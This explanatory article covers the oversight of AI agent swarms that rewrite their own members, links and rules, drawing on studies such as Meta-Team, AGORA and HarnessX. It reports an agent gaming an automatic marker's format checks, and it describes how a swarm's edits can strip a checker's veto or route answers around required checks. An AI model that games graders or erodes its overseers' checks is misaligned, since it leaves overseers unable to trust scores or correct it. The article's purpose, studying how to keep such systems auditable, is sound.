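# Overseeing swarms of AI agents that change their own members and structure

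## What a self-modifying swarm is and what in it can change

A self-modifying swarm is a group of AI agents that can make lasting changes to its members and to how they work together. It may rewrite an agent's instructions, add or remove agents, open or close communication channels between them, and revise its rules for making decisions. The published examples are mostly small research systems from 2025 and 2026 that write software, answer research questions or handle office work.

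The argument for letting a swarm change itself is that hand-designed swarms fail in ways their designers cannot foresee. In *Evolve as a Team*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared hand-designed swarms with a single agent on the same language model, and the swarms scored lower on six of nine benchmark measures. Misunderstandings between agents and errors that spread from one agent to the next appear only once work is under way, and Hao and colleagues argue that no specification written in advance can remove them all. But whoever is responsible for a self-modifying swarm is responsible for something that keeps changing. The version that passed a test in March may have different members, tools and rules from the version at work in May. This raises the questions of whether people, and the agents themselves, can understand how the swarm changes, and what evidence would show that it is getting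 better.

### Agent, scaffold, swarm

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps nothing between conversations and cannot act on anything. An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, able to act through tools and messages. The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is everything around the model that shapes the agent's behaviour: its instructions, memory, tools (such as a web search or a calculator) and the control code that feeds results back to the model until the task ends. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* that two agents can run on the same model and still be different agents because their scaffolds give them different roles.

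A swarm is a group of agents, of any size, treated as one system. The swarms in Hao and colleagues' experiments started with one to four agents. A swarm's structure is its roles, communication links, permissions and decision rules. Its constitution is the set of written rules that every agent receives, and the swarm may have permission to revise those rules.

The running example is a small invented swarm with three agents: a chair, a searcher and a checker. It answers questions such as which of four bridges carries the most traffic per lane. The chair splits up the question, asks the searcher for traffic counts and lane numbers, drafts an answer, passes it to the checker and submits the result. The searcher can search the web, the checker has a calculator, and the two never write to each other. Under the swarm's constitution, agents may use only figures that have a source, and the chair decides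 when an answer is ready. After each task, the three agents learn the correct answer, discuss what went wrong and propose changes. The chair keeps a change only if the checker agrees.

### The formal description

Hao and colleagues, whose own system is called Meta-Team, write a swarm as a pair:

M = (A, O)

A is the set of agents, each consisting of a language model and a scaffold. O is the orchestration, which consists of protocols and a shared scaffold. The protocols determine when and how agents exchange information and hand over intermediate results. Every agent can see the shared scaffold, which holds the roster of members, the organisation and the constitution. In the bridge swarm, A has three agents, the protocols cover the two links that run through the chair, and the shared scaffold holds the list of members and the two rules.

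Running the swarm on a task x yields an experience e = (x, τ, r), where r is the outcome (the answer and its score, say) and τ is the trace. A trace is the full record of a run: model outputs, tool calls and messages. In a swarm it interleaves one chain of steps for each agent with the events that pass between agents, which is why it is so much harder to read than the log of a single program. After k tasks the swarm becomes

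M(k+1) = Ω(M(k), e(1), …, e(k))

where Ω is whatever procedure turns experience into changes. An edit is one change to an agent or to the structure that persists into later tasks. One application of Ω may make several edits or none, and a complete sequence of edits from a starting swarm is an evolution run.

The formula deliberately leaves open who carries out Ω, which could be a human engineer, a separate program or the members. It also leaves open how much of the past Ω takes into account. In Meta-Team's own algorithm, each update draws on the latest task and the current scaffolds, so a lesson from an earlier task survives only if an earlier edit recorded it. The formula also does not require M(k+1) to be better than M(k). *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines a similar update step but adds the objective that expected performance,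 averaged over a range of tasks, should not fall from one generation to the next. It seems wiser to leave this requirement out of the definition, because testing it takes experiments, sometimes expensive ones, while anyone can observe that a swarm's files have changed.

### What can change

Instructions are the easiest part of an agent to edit and read. In MorphAgent, which Qi and colleagues survey, agents rewrite their own role profiles in response to scores for how clear the role is, how much it differs from the other roles and how well it fits the task. Memory is nearly as accessible. Richelieu, an agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, stores judgements of its past sub-goals and credibility scores for its opponents, and retrieves them when a similar situation comes up. In a swarm, an agent can also store a teammate profile, which contains notes on another agent's strengths, weaknesses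 and habits.

Tools can change too. *HiVA* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grows a network from one agent. A language model reads the feedback on each agent's work and rewrites that agent's prompt and tool definitions.

The fourth part of an agent that can change is its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Optima, another system in Qi and colleagues' survey, trains a single model that all its agents share, with rewards for success, brevity and readability, and cuts the text its agents generate by 90%. A change to weights leaves no text for an overseer to read, and if the agents share one model, it alters all of them at once. Meta-Team does not change weights or the underlying tool interfaces, which Hao and colleagues list both as a reason its changes are interpretable and as a limitation.

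A swarm can also change its structure, which includes its members, the links between them, and the rules they follow. One of Meta-Team's swarms began as a chair with three workers and added two more workers while it practised on long documents. In HiVA, each agent may respond to feedback by gaining a successor, losing one, connecting directly to the agent that assembles the final answer, or staying as it is. These few options allow many structures, because n agents form n(n−1)/2 pairs and each pair may or may not be linked. Three agents allow 8 patterns of two-way links, four allow 64, and ten allow about 35 trillion. A swarm changes its rules by amending its constitution. One Meta-Team swarm added a rule that every looked-up value must carry its source and a level of confidence, after its web searcher had passed on estimated figures without marking them as estimates.

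Ω itself can change. Zong and colleagues break it into five decisions: what to change, when, how to produce the variants, where (both the field of work and the setting, such as a sandbox) and how to judge the result. The acceptance gate, the rule for deciding whether to keep a proposed edit, is part of the last decision. In what they call meta co-evolution, the system revises Ω in light of its current state and trace, then applies the revised Ω to itself. They find very few examples so far. Most of the related systems revise the procedure of a single agent. The one system they name that goes further, RQGM, changes its task-solving agents and its evaluators together and uses feedback from both to guide later changes.

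Here is one edit of each kind to the bridge swarm.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The searcher returns the figure the chair asked for | The searcher returns the figure, its source and whether it is an estimate |
| Memory | The chair has no notes on the searcher | The chair's teammate profile of the searcher reads "does not flag estimates; ask" |
| Tools | The checker has a calculator | The checker can also open web pages and read the searcher's sources |
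| Weights | All three agents run on one general model | They run on that model after further training on the swarm's successful traces |
| Membership | Three agents | A second searcher joins and looks up every figure independently |
| Links | The searcher reports only to the chair | The searcher also sends its figures straight to the checker |
| Rules | The chair decides when an answer is ready | No answer goes out until the checker approves it |
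| Procedure Ω | The chair keeps an edit only if the checker agrees | The chair alone decides which edits to keep |

These categories record where an edit is made, and the same behaviour can often be set in several places. If the agents agree that estimates need a flag, they can write this into the searcher's instructions or into the constitution, and tomorrow's answers will look the same either way. But if a second searcher joins next week, only the constitutional rule applies to it. Edits also affect one another. The chair's note that the searcher does not flag estimates becomes false when the searcher's instructions change, and it stays in the file until something updates it. The edit in the last row of the table looks routine but removes the checker's veto over every later edit, including any that would restore the veto.

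### Changes that look similar

A change counts as an edit only if it outlasts the task. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) also require that an update to a self-evolving agent change its behaviour persistently, which excludes the transient effect of following an instruction. They add that the update must come from experience. A practical test for an edit is to compare everything stored about the swarm, including weights, at the start of one task and the start of the next.

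Plenty of adaptive systems fail that test. Some orchestrators, which are agents that direct others, create helpers as they go. AutoAgents, from 2023, creates a set of agents for each task and does not keep them afterwards. If the chair of the bridge swarm called up five temporary searchers for a long question and then let them go, M(k+1) would equal M(k). Qi and colleagues classify methods by whether their changes outlast the task. Their table of methods that reorganise a whole swarm has twelve entries, and all five that alter roles or membership do so only for the current task. So lasting changes of membership are rarer than the literature's free use of the word "evolution" suggests. Meta-Team recruits agents for each task from a standing pool and can also change the pool, but only a change to the pool is an edit.

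A designer's search for a better system from outside is also different from self-modification. *SwarmAgentic* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes a population of candidate agent layouts and scores each one. A language model diagnoses the flaws, and the program revises each candidate using that candidate's best earlier version and the best candidate in the population as guides. After a set number of rounds, it returns the top scorer. The "swarm" in the name is the population of candidates, a usage taken from the optimisation method that inspired the program. On a travel-planning benchmark with GPT-4o, the resulting system fully met the requirements in 32.2% of cases, against 8.9% for an earlier automated design method. The agents inside a candidate take no part in its redesign, and the search produces a finished system that somebody can inspect before using it.

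HiVA is a borderline case. Its published algorithm takes one instruction, revises the network over several rounds and returns both the network and an answer. The revisions count as edits if the operator reuses the network for the next task, as Tang and colleagues envisage, but if it is discarded, they were only an indirect way of solving one problem.

A single agent that rewrites its own scaffold makes persistent changes, and the formula covers it as a swarm with one member. Two examples are Gödel Agent, which revises its own machinery for self-modification, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Neither has any structure between agents, such as links to rewire or teammate profiles that can go stale, so Zong and colleagues treat Gödel Agent as a precursor. We can still learn a good deal from single-agent experiments about acceptance gates and edits to instructions,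 memory and tools. We can learn much less from them about membership and links, so applying any of their results to swarms requires caution.

### From rule-based agents to Meta-Team

Groups of programs that reorganise themselves are older than language models. *An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems* (Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser, 1990) describes agents made of if-then rules that had to meet real-time deadlines. An overloaded agent split so that its parts could run in parallel, and when the load fell, agents merged and freed the hardware. *Organization self-design of distributed production systems* (Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo, 1992) presents splitting and merging as two basic operations that change the population of agents and the distribution of knowledge among them. It also formalises what agents know about which of them might interact and which must. The swarm changed its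 own membership while it worked, but the set of changes it could make was small enough to list in full.

Language models removed that limit by making an agent's role a piece of text that another model could rewrite. Qi and colleagues describe the systems that followed. GPTSwarm (2024) treated a set of language agents as a graph and used reinforcement learning to search for better arrangements of that graph. ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) had a model program whole new agent systems and store each tested design in a growing archive that informed later ones. AFlow searched only workflows assembled from predefined operations, and found some with which small models outperformed GPT-4o at 4.55% of its running cost. In all three, a dedicated process designed the system, rather than the working agents themselves.

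Over the following two years, swarms began doing some of that work themselves. AgentNet (2025) removed the central orchestrator. Each agent decides whether to carry out a task, split it or pass it on, and the strength of each link follows a running average of past success. HiVA let prompts, tools and links change together. In Meta-Team (2026), the members themselves discuss what went wrong and write the edits.

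### What oversight requires

An overseer is a person or institution responsible for understanding and judging the swarm, and for stopping it if necessary. Zong and colleagues ask that self-directed evolution stay auditable and interruptible, through sandboxes, continuous monitoring, rollback to verified states and points where humans can step in. They say that these are aims and that they develop no concrete safeguards for them. These measures depend on three abilities: understanding the swarm, evaluating it and intervening in it.

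Understanding an edit means knowing what it altered, why, and what it should do to the swarm's behaviour. Traces help, as does a change manifest, which is attached to an edit and lists what it alters and which results it should change. Evaluating an edit means finding out whether the swarm does better or worse with it. This normally requires held-out tasks, which played no part in producing or selecting the edits. Evaluation should guard against false acceptance, which is keeping an edit that does not improve true performance. Intervening means refusing an edit, halting the swarm, or restoring an earlier recorded version (a rollback).

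An overseer can have one of these abilities without the others. In the bridge swarm, anyone who reads the searcher's new instruction to flag estimates can understand it, but reading it does not show whether the answers have become more accurate. With the retrained weights, the overseer might measure a rise from 70 to 78 correct answers on 100 held-out questions without knowing what the model now does differently. An overseer with a saved copy and permission to restore it can roll back a change without understanding it or measuring its effect. But an overseer who cannot tell which edit did the damage may not know which copy to restore, and may have to discard good edits along with the bad one.

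## Who may change the swarm, and what follows from it

There are four permissions involved in changing a swarm: to propose an edit, to object to it, to decide whether it takes effect, and to revert it later. In the bridge swarm, all three agents may propose edits. The chair decides whether to keep an edit but needs the checker's agreement to do so, so the checker can veto an edit by objecting. No agent in the swarm can revert an edit, so if one turns out badly, the agents have to propose and accept another that cancels it.

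A permission can be held by an agent, a person, or a program that applies a fixed rule. Permissions can also differ from one part of the swarm to another. For example, an agent may decide on its own instructions but not on which agents belong to the swarm. An objection may bind the decider, count as one vote among several, or be a comment that the decider can ignore.

Authority over the work is separate from authority to change the swarm. A chair usually receives the task, calls on the other agents and submits the answer, and it would do so even in a swarm that never changed. The same agent often decides on changes to the swarm too, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one kind of authority to the other.

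### One cycle of Meta-Team

In Meta-Team, the permissions change hands within a single cycle, which runs after every task. Hao and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a question from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. A spreadsheet lists the books somebody read in 2022, and the swarm has to find the one they read most slowly, in words per day. The planner, which chairs the swarm, had one agent work out the reading days from the spreadsheet and another look up the word counts online. For the lesser-known books, the web searcher found only estimates, and it passed them on without marking them as estimates. The estimate for the correct book was too high, so the swarm picked the wrong one.

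The system then sends every agent the submitted answer, the verdict, the correct answer, a diagnosis of the error and the records of who did and said what. This is generous feedback, since in ordinary use often nobody can supply the correct answer.

The agents begin by revising themselves. Each one reviews its successes, mistakes and wasted effort, and considers how to handle a similar task next time. It may ask teammates how its output affected their work. It then adds a patch to its own instructions or writes a skill, which is a stored procedure for later use. Each agent proposes and decides on its own changes without needing another agent's consent. In the book example, the agents could not find the fault this way, because each had acted sensibly on what it knew.

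The agents then update their notes on one another. Only pairs that exchanged messages do this, and they reread only those messages. The planner saw that the correct book should have had the lowest rate, traced the problem to a suspiciously high word count and asked the web searcher about it. The searcher confirmed that the count was an estimate. Both agents updated their teammate profiles and recorded that looked-up values need a source and a level of confidence.

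In the last step, every agent can send suggestions to the chair. The chair considers whether the swarm is the right size, whether any work went unchecked, whether any agent had too little to do, and where the work stalled. It can then add or remove a role or amend the constitution. In the example, it made the note a rule for every agent and added that agents must verify low-confidence values again before using them in an important calculation.

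Before an edit takes effect, the software checks that roles are consistent, tools exist, the format is valid and the edit is within budget. It doesn't check whether the edit will improve the swarm's performance. The chair therefore decides on changes to the roster and constitution, the others can only suggest them, and no rule reverts an edit that lowers performance.

### What the cycle achieved

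Hao and colleagues let swarms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 practise on about 20 tasks per benchmark or part of a benchmark, froze them, and tested them on other tasks. Meta-Team scored highest on all nine measures, averaging 62.7, against 56.1 for the same swarm before any changes and 56.8 for a single agent. Its lead over both the starting swarm and MASFly, an earlier method in which one central analyser proposes the revisions, was statistically significant on six measures and inconclusive on the other three, which include GAIA. The significance tests cover only these two comparisons and leave out the closest rival on average, AOrchestra, which creates temporary helpers for each task and scored 57.8.

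To see which steps mattered, each was removed in turn on two benchmarks, software repairs to the Ansible project and open-ended research reports. Without self-revision, the score fell by 5.4 points on Ansible and 7.9 on the reports. Without the notes on teammates it fell by 3.2 and 1.4, and without changes to the roster and constitution by 2.0 and 3.7. The swarm without self-revision scored 47.9 on the reports, slightly below the 49.5 of the swarm that never changed. So most of the benefit came from edits that each agent could make without anyone's consent, and on the reports, new roles and rules brought no gain without those edits.

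Discussion between members also raised the score. With Meta-Team's exchanges between agents, the swarm scored 53.9 on Ansible. It scored 49.8 when a single analyser read the whole trace and wrote the edits, and 44.5 when separate analysers read each agent's part in isolation.

An evolution run involves many choices by language models, so a good result could be luck. Hao and colleagues therefore repeated the whole process from scratch three times on three benchmarks. On Ansible, the evolved swarms averaged 53.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6, a solid gain over the starting swarm's 42.7. On the research reports, they averaged 53.7 against 49.3. The paper's main result for that benchmark is 55.8, which looks like a somewhat favourable run. On GAIA2-mini, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the gain is uncertain because it was only 3.1 points and the evolved swarms had a standard deviation of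 2.4.

In all of these experiments, the chair made the final decisions about the roster and the constitution, so we cannot tell from them whether a swarm would do better if its members voted or if the chair had to earn its position.

### Four ways to share out the permissions

Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) tested this in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*. Their framework, AGORA, keeps Meta-Team's three steps and varies who holds which permission. It also varies the members' ability by using a weaker and a stronger Qwen model. Swarms are all weak, all strong or mixed. In mixed swarms, the strong model goes only to the role that limits performance most, such as the web searcher on GAIA, and a weak agent starts as chair. Working alone on GAIA, the weak model solved 20.8% of tasks and the strong one 51.7%.

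Under *none*, one of the four decision structures, every agent may propose changes to the swarm, nobody can object, and every proposal goes forward. The agents keep no notes on one another. Under *collaboration*, every agent may propose changes, and the teammates who took part in the task review each proposal. The review ends once a majority of these teammates have commented or 180 seconds have passed. The proposal fails if more reviews oppose it than support it, and the chair's own opinion has no weight.

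Under *conformity*, the chair alone proposes and decides. The others can send it suggestions but have no way to object, which makes this the structure closest to Meta-Team's own. Under *competition*, the chair alone proposes, its teammates, who can see comparative scores, review the proposals, and the chair decides after reading the reviews. At the end of each round, the highest-scoring role becomes chair. If there is a tie for first, the current chair stays.

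In all four structures, an acceptance gate outside the agents' control holds the permission to revert. It undoes a round of changes to the swarm only if the revised swarm does clearly worse on 20 held-out tasks. A cap also limits each round to two role changes and two bundles of other edits. In trial runs without the cap, swarms that started with six roles grew to as many as 17. But neither the gate nor the cap applies when competition moves the chair. The agents cannot reverse the move either, because the software discards any proposal to remove the chair.

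Hwang and colleagues combined these structures with three ways for individual agents to learn: Meta-Team's self-revision, SkillOpt and MemRL. In SkillOpt, the strong model uses graded traces to draft a skill document for each role, which the role adopts only if it clearly does better with it on held-out tasks. In MemRL, each role has a bank of summaries of past attempts and retrieves those that resemble the present task and have a record of success. The strong model writes the skills and memories even for an all-weak swarm, so the agents in those runs have some help in changing themselves. SkillOpt and MemRL ran for four rounds and Meta-Team for one.

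The benchmarks were GAIA, LoCoBench (programming tasks that require reading a large codebase) and OfficeQA Pro (numerical questions about long documents). Three kinds of membership, three ways of learning and three benchmarks make 27 settings, each tested under four structures.

### What the structures did to the scores

Letting a swarm change without a social structure (*none*) achieved little. The score fell in 11 of the 27 settings and rose by at most 4.3 points in another 12. In the other four, all with all-strong swarms, it rose by 13.8 to 16.7 points. In 17 settings the evolved swarm still scored below a single strong agent that had learned by the same method.

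With a suitable structure, the gains could be much larger. The best result came from the mixed swarm on GAIA, which scored 74.2% when it learned by SkillOpt under competition. A strong agent that had learned alone by the same method scored 49.2%. But competition could also make a swarm much worse. An all-weak swarm on LoCoBench, learning by Meta-Team's method, solved 52.9% of tasks before any changes, 22.6% after evolving under competition, and 59.3% after evolving under collaboration.

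Hwang and colleagues report that the best of the three social structures beat *none* in 24 of the 27 settings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if all four conditions were equally good, the best of three would still beat the fourth by luck about three times in four, or in about 20 of the 27 settings. Their task-by-task comparison found a significant advantage in seven settings, and they call even those significance levels optimistic because they picked the best structure after seeing the results.

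They also ran evolution only once per condition. The margin of plus or minus 3.8 points on the 74.2% comes from testing the same finished swarm three times, so it does not measure variation between evolution runs. Hao and colleagues found a small spread across Meta-Team runs, but that is not enough to show that a second run here would give a similar result, because the Meta-Team swarms used a much stronger model and kept the same chair throughout.

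AGORA is also a rough check on Meta-Team. Under conformity, with Meta-Team's learning method, the nine swarms gained about 2.4 points on average over their own starting scores, and only one gained more than 3.5. Hao and colleagues reported an average gain of 6.6. The smaller gain in AGORA suggests that Meta-Team's gains depend on conditions that a small open model does not meet, but it does not refute the earlier result, because the two set-ups differ in models, time limits and gate.

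### How authority moved to one agent

Hwang and colleagues attribute the successes to authority moving to the most capable member, after which the others mostly stopped working. The mixed GAIA swarm shows this most clearly. At the start, the weak planner held the chair and relayed pieces of each question to the strong web searcher. This took 46.8 model calls per session, about twice as many as the strong agent needed alone. After the first round, the web searcher won the chair through competition. It then did nearly everything itself, and calls fell to 19.4 per session.

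The authority that mattered here was authority over the work. Each structure in AGORA also has its own prompts and rules on sharing information, so we cannot attribute a difference between two structures to a single permission to change the swarm. Only the competition structure had a rule for passing the chair to another agent, and its best results came when that rule picked a strong agent.

The rule did not do so reliably. Under SkillOpt and Meta-Team, a role's score is the success rate on the tasks in which it took part, regardless of what it contributed. When the web searcher took the chair in the 74.2% run, nine of its 16 tasks had succeeded, a score of 0.56, compared with ten of the planner's 20, a score of 0.50. With one fewer success, the searcher would have tied and the planner would have kept the chair for at least another round.

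Chance similarly hurt the all-weak LoCoBench swarm, which fell to 22.6%. A file reader replaced the planner as chair with ten successes in 19 tasks, against the planner's ten in 20. Its record was better because it had not taken part in one task that the swarm failed.

The chair changed 20 times across all the competition runs, and 13 of the new chairs ran on the weak model. On OfficeQA Pro, every change of chair in a mixed swarm promoted a weak role, and with SkillOpt the swarm ended at 15.1%, compared with 21.5% under *none*. On GAIA, the agent responsible for reading files became chair three times, twice based on a single solved task, although the experiment used only questions without attached files.

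A good choice of chair doesn't fully explain the result, either. When Hwang and colleagues gave the planner the strong model too, competition with SkillOpt again moved the chair to the strong web searcher, but the swarm reached only 54.2%. They argue that a leader also develops within its team. In the 74.2% run, the web searcher adopted two of its four candidate skills, while the strong agent learning alone adopted none of four. The web searcher solved 35 task attempts that the lone agent failed, and failed five that the lone agent solved. This fits the claim that teammates helped the leader learn, but it would also fit a lucky draw of two good skills. One evolution run per condition is too few to tell which explanation is right.

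It may be important that a rule moved the chair, rather than the agents' own agreement. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied swarms that organised themselves and found that they did not defer to their best member. The agents averaged their views with the expert's, and performance fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the agents knew who the expert was. Larger swarms did worse. This averaging also made the swarms more robust against adversarial input, so a swarm that hands everything to its best member may give up some protection.

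### When the other agents stop working

Not every successful swarm shrank. In the mixed swarm on LoCoBench, weak agents read the code while the strong developer wrote the solution. Before any changes, this swarm scored 80.5% and ran out of time in 5.4% of sessions, while the strong agent alone scored 73.1% and ran out of time in 12.8%. After SkillOpt and competition, the swarm still used 4.55 agents per session. This is consistent with *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), which concludes from earlier experiments that swarms tend to help where the work splits into parallel parts and to do harm where the steps depend closely on one another. In Meta-Team, extra workers also helped on long documents. When Hao and colleagues restricted an evolved swarm of six agents to two, its average pass rate fell by 3.6 points.

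In the all-strong LoCoBench swarm, by contrast, dividing the work mostly added waiting. Under conformity with SkillOpt, the chair wrote a rule telling the planner to implement the solution itself and removed the developer within two rounds. The score rose from 63.0% to 87.2%, with one active agent.

The experimental set-up may have exaggerated this benefit. Sessions that ran longer than 900 seconds counted as failures, and up to six sessions shared the same processors, so a swarm with many active agents slowed itself down. As the LoCoBench swarm shrank, the share of sessions that ran over the limit fell from 23.2% to 4.4%. If all the sessions that no longer ran over succeeded, they would account for 18.8 of the 24.2 points gained. The time limit can explain less of the 25.9-point gain on GAIA, because only 7.5% of the mixed swarm's sessions ran over to begin with.

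It is also hard to say which swarms will shrink, or which structure suits which members. Hwang and colleagues sort the swarms by how well their members do alone, but in their data, ability varies with the benchmark. Members scoring close to zero appear only on OfficeQA Pro, and members scoring above 70% only on LoCoBench. The pattern might therefore reflect the type of task instead of the members' ability.

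Their runs with other models only partly separate the two. With a pair of Mistral models of similar ability on LoCoBench, the all-strong swarm grew instead of shrinking under conformity, competition and *none*. It went from six roles to as many as eleven, and more of its sessions ran out of time. Conformity was the best structure for the Qwen swarm, at 87.2%, but the worst for the Mistral swarm, which fell from 55.2% before any changes to 31.3%.

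### What an overseer sees in the score

An overseer who received only the mixed GAIA swarm's score would not see the rest of the table, which shows what Hwang and colleagues recorded in the final tests of that swarm and of the strong agent alone.

| Condition | Chair | Active agents per session | Model calls per session | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent alone, before changes | None | 1.00 | 22.6 | 51.7 |
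| Swarm before changes | Planner (weak) | 2.76 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| SkillOpt, *none* | Planner (weak) | 2.97 | 39.6 | 51.7 |
| SkillOpt, competition | Web searcher (strong) | 1.38 | 19.4 | 74.2 |
| Meta-Team, competition | Web searcher (strong) | 1.01 | 17.0 | 63.3 |
| MemRL, competition | Planner (weak) | 2.98 | 40.0 | 50.8 |

Under Meta-Team, the score rose from 48.3% to 63.3%, but the swarm almost ceased to be a swarm, so the rise does not show that its agents learned to work together. Similar scores can also come from very different numbers of active agents. On LoCoBench with SkillOpt, the mixed swarm under competition solved 82.5% of tasks with 4.55 active agents, while the all-strong swarm under collaboration solved 82.8% with one. Collaboration gives every agent the right to propose and review, but these broad permissions did not keep the work spread among the agents.

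The collapse into one agent matters to an overseer who approved the swarm because of its internal checks. The designers of the GAIA swarm had tried to prevent it. They gave the planner no search tools, so that it had to delegate, and the constitution required every answer to pass through a separate agent that checked it against the question and the required format. But the web searcher did have search tools, and once it held the chair it could finish a task alone. With 1.01 active agents per session, hardly any answers can have gone through the separate check. An overseer would also have had fewer messages to read, with an average of 2.3 per session under competition, down from 20.4 before any changes.

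The right to object can disappear in the same way, without any change to the constitution or the permission settings. In AGORA, only teammates who took part in a task may review the proposals that come out of it. If one agent did all the work, nobody can review its proposal, and under the rules it moves on after 180 seconds. Under collaboration there are then no opposing reviews to count, and under competition the chair decides, who is the same agent that made the proposal.

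The smaller swarm still solved more tasks with fewer calls, and one agent's trace is easier to follow than three interleaved ones. But it needs a different assessment. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that comparisons of revised swarms count model calls, communication and delay, and examine whether the new roles or rules change which errors the agents catch and correct. Pappu and colleagues advise comparing a swarm with its best individual member. For the bridge swarm, the overseer could easily find out that a new assessment is due by logging who submitted each answer and how often the checker took part. If the checker went from taking part in every question to one in fifty, it could still veto edits, but it would be voting with little experience of how the swarm now works.

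## Whether people can follow how the swarm changes

An overseer who logs which agent submitted each answer can notice that the checker has dropped out of the bridge swarm's work, but the log alone won't show why or which answers will suffer. A change can be recorded without anyone explaining it, and the overseer may understand very little even when the records are complete and the explanations are fluent.

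### Record, explanation and understanding

An overseer may have an accurate record of an edit and an accurate explanation for it, and still not know how the swarm will behave tomorrow. For the edit that has the searcher name its sources and flag estimates, the record consists of the old text, the new text, the date and the name of the agent that made the change. The explanation is the searcher's statement that the chair had been treating estimates as official counts. Neither covers how the chair will respond to the edit. Now that the chair sees how many figures are estimates, it might keep sending the searcher back for better ones until time runs out.

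Overseers who understand an edit can predict which results it will change, in which direction, and which results it will leave alone. Asking for these predictions is a better test than asking overseers whether they understand the edit, because a clear explanation can leave people feeling that they understand more than they do.

Scoring such a forecast requires checking both how many of its predictions came true and how many of the actual changes it predicted. Say the bridge swarm gets 30 of 100 test questions wrong, and the overseer predicts that the new instruction will fix ten of them, all about bridges without official traffic counts. After the edit, eight of those ten are right, so 80% of the predictions came true. But 15 other answers also changed, six of them from right to wrong. The overseer therefore predicted only 8 of the 23 changes, or 35%, and none of the six new errors.

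Some answers would also have changed without any edit, because language models do not give the same answer every time. If the swarm gets a question right on half its attempts, a wrong answer yesterday has an even chance of becoming a right answer today. A forecaster who predicts that such answers will change will be right about 50% of the time while knowing nothing about the edit. Running the unedited swarm again at the same time shows how often the same forecasts come true without the edit.

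Predicting an edit's effect is still an imperfect test of whether an overseer understands it. An experienced overseer may predict well from habit, without knowing how the edit works, and then fail on the first unfamiliar one. Another may understand the mechanism but predict wrongly because the effect is too small to show up in 100 questions. But if overseers repeatedly expect the wrong results, reading and approving each edit offers little protection.

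### Change manifests in HarnessX

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built forecasts of this kind into *HarnessX*, a system that rewrites the scaffold of a single agent, so its results apply to edits to instructions, tools and memory, and only indirectly to links between agents. A separate language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, does the rewriting. After each round of tasks, it summarises the traces, decides what to try, writes candidate edits and criticises them. A fixed program then accepts or rejects each candidate.

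The scaffold consists of components that attach to one of eight points in the agent's work, such as the start of a task or the moment before a tool call. An edit can therefore be recorded as adding, replacing or removing specific components. Each candidate edit has a change manifest that lists the components it edits, the behaviour it is expected to produce, and the tasks it is expected to improve or make worse. The gate rejects any candidate with an incomplete manifest. The system keeps a version to roll back to for every accepted edit, and archives rejected edits with the reason for rejection.

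So an overseer of *HarnessX* has a good record of every edit and an explanation to go with it. Unusually, the explanation comes with a list of named tasks that should now succeed, which is easy to check in the next round. A general claim such as "this edit improves retrieval" would be hard to refute.

The traces behind these edits are far too long for anyone to read. One round on GAIA, with 103 questions and two attempts at each, produces about 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 500 hours to read them. The summarising step cuts the traces to about 10,000 tokens, or half an hour's reading. That averages fewer than 100 tokens per question, which have to cover whether the agent solved it, the type of failure, the component that seems responsible and some excerpts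 as evidence.

The summaries seem to keep what the system needs. When Chen and colleagues replaced the four steps with one agent that had to truncate the traces, accuracy on GAIA was 86.4%, compared with 87.4% for the version with summaries, a difference well within chance. That version also used about 12% fewer tokens. This comparison shows that a language model can write equally good edits from the summaries, but not that a person can use them to follow the changes.

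A summary can also correctly report that an agent succeeded but leave out how. In round 10 of one GAIA run, an edit raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%. The manifest listed better retrieval as the expected improvement, and retrieval did improve for most of the newly solved questions. But the agent passed some of the others by exploiting regularities in how the automatic marker checked the format of answers. A reader who only compared the expected improvements with the new scores could have counted those as correct forecasts. An analysis of the traces one round later exposed the problem, and the system then restricted the tool.

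Compressing a swarm's record can also lose the connection between one agent's step and the next. For example, the searcher might find an estimate, the chair might pass on the number without its source, and the checker might confirm the arithmetic. An agent-by-agent summary would list that the searcher found a figure, the chair drafted an answer, and the checker found no error. Each entry is true, but none shows the fault, that the checker never saw where the figure came from. This may explain why separate analysers in Hao and colleagues' experiment did worse than one that read the whole trace.

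### When the forecasts stop coming true

*HarnessX* measures how accurate the forecasts in manifests are, which is rare. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks done through text commands, 80% of the changes forecast for round 3 came true. By round 7, none did. Between rounds 4 and 7, the system mostly reworded prompts and gained less than one point per round. It made one larger change to the scaffold, in round 6, and one of the seven forecasts for that change came true.

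Chen and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the system had run out of useful changes to the prompts, and suggest that it had too little experience of larger changes to forecast their effects. The shortage of failures may also have contributed. At its best, the agent solved 94.8% of the 134 tasks, and any forecasts about the remaining seven were about tasks that no earlier edit had fixed. The percentages are also rough because there were so few forecasts per round.

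The score reached its highest value in round 7, when none of the forecasts came true. This should worry an overseer, because somebody who watched only the score would have seen the best result so far and missed that the manifests no longer predicted what the edits did.

A good record of forecasts is not reassuring by itself either. On a customer-service benchmark, 41 of 45 forecasts came true over five rounds. The next edit of the same kind cut the agent's compliance with the rules by 14 points, and this harm had built up over several accepted edits. The measure counts only how many expected changes happened, so it misses changes that nobody expected, like the six spoiled answers in the bridge example.

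The model that wrote the edits also made all of these forecasts, so they measure whether the system can predict the effects of its own work. *HarnessX* allows human approval of risky edits, but the experiments did not use it, so they don't show how well a person would have predicted the effects. A sceptical person might have done better in round 7 by predicting that little would change.

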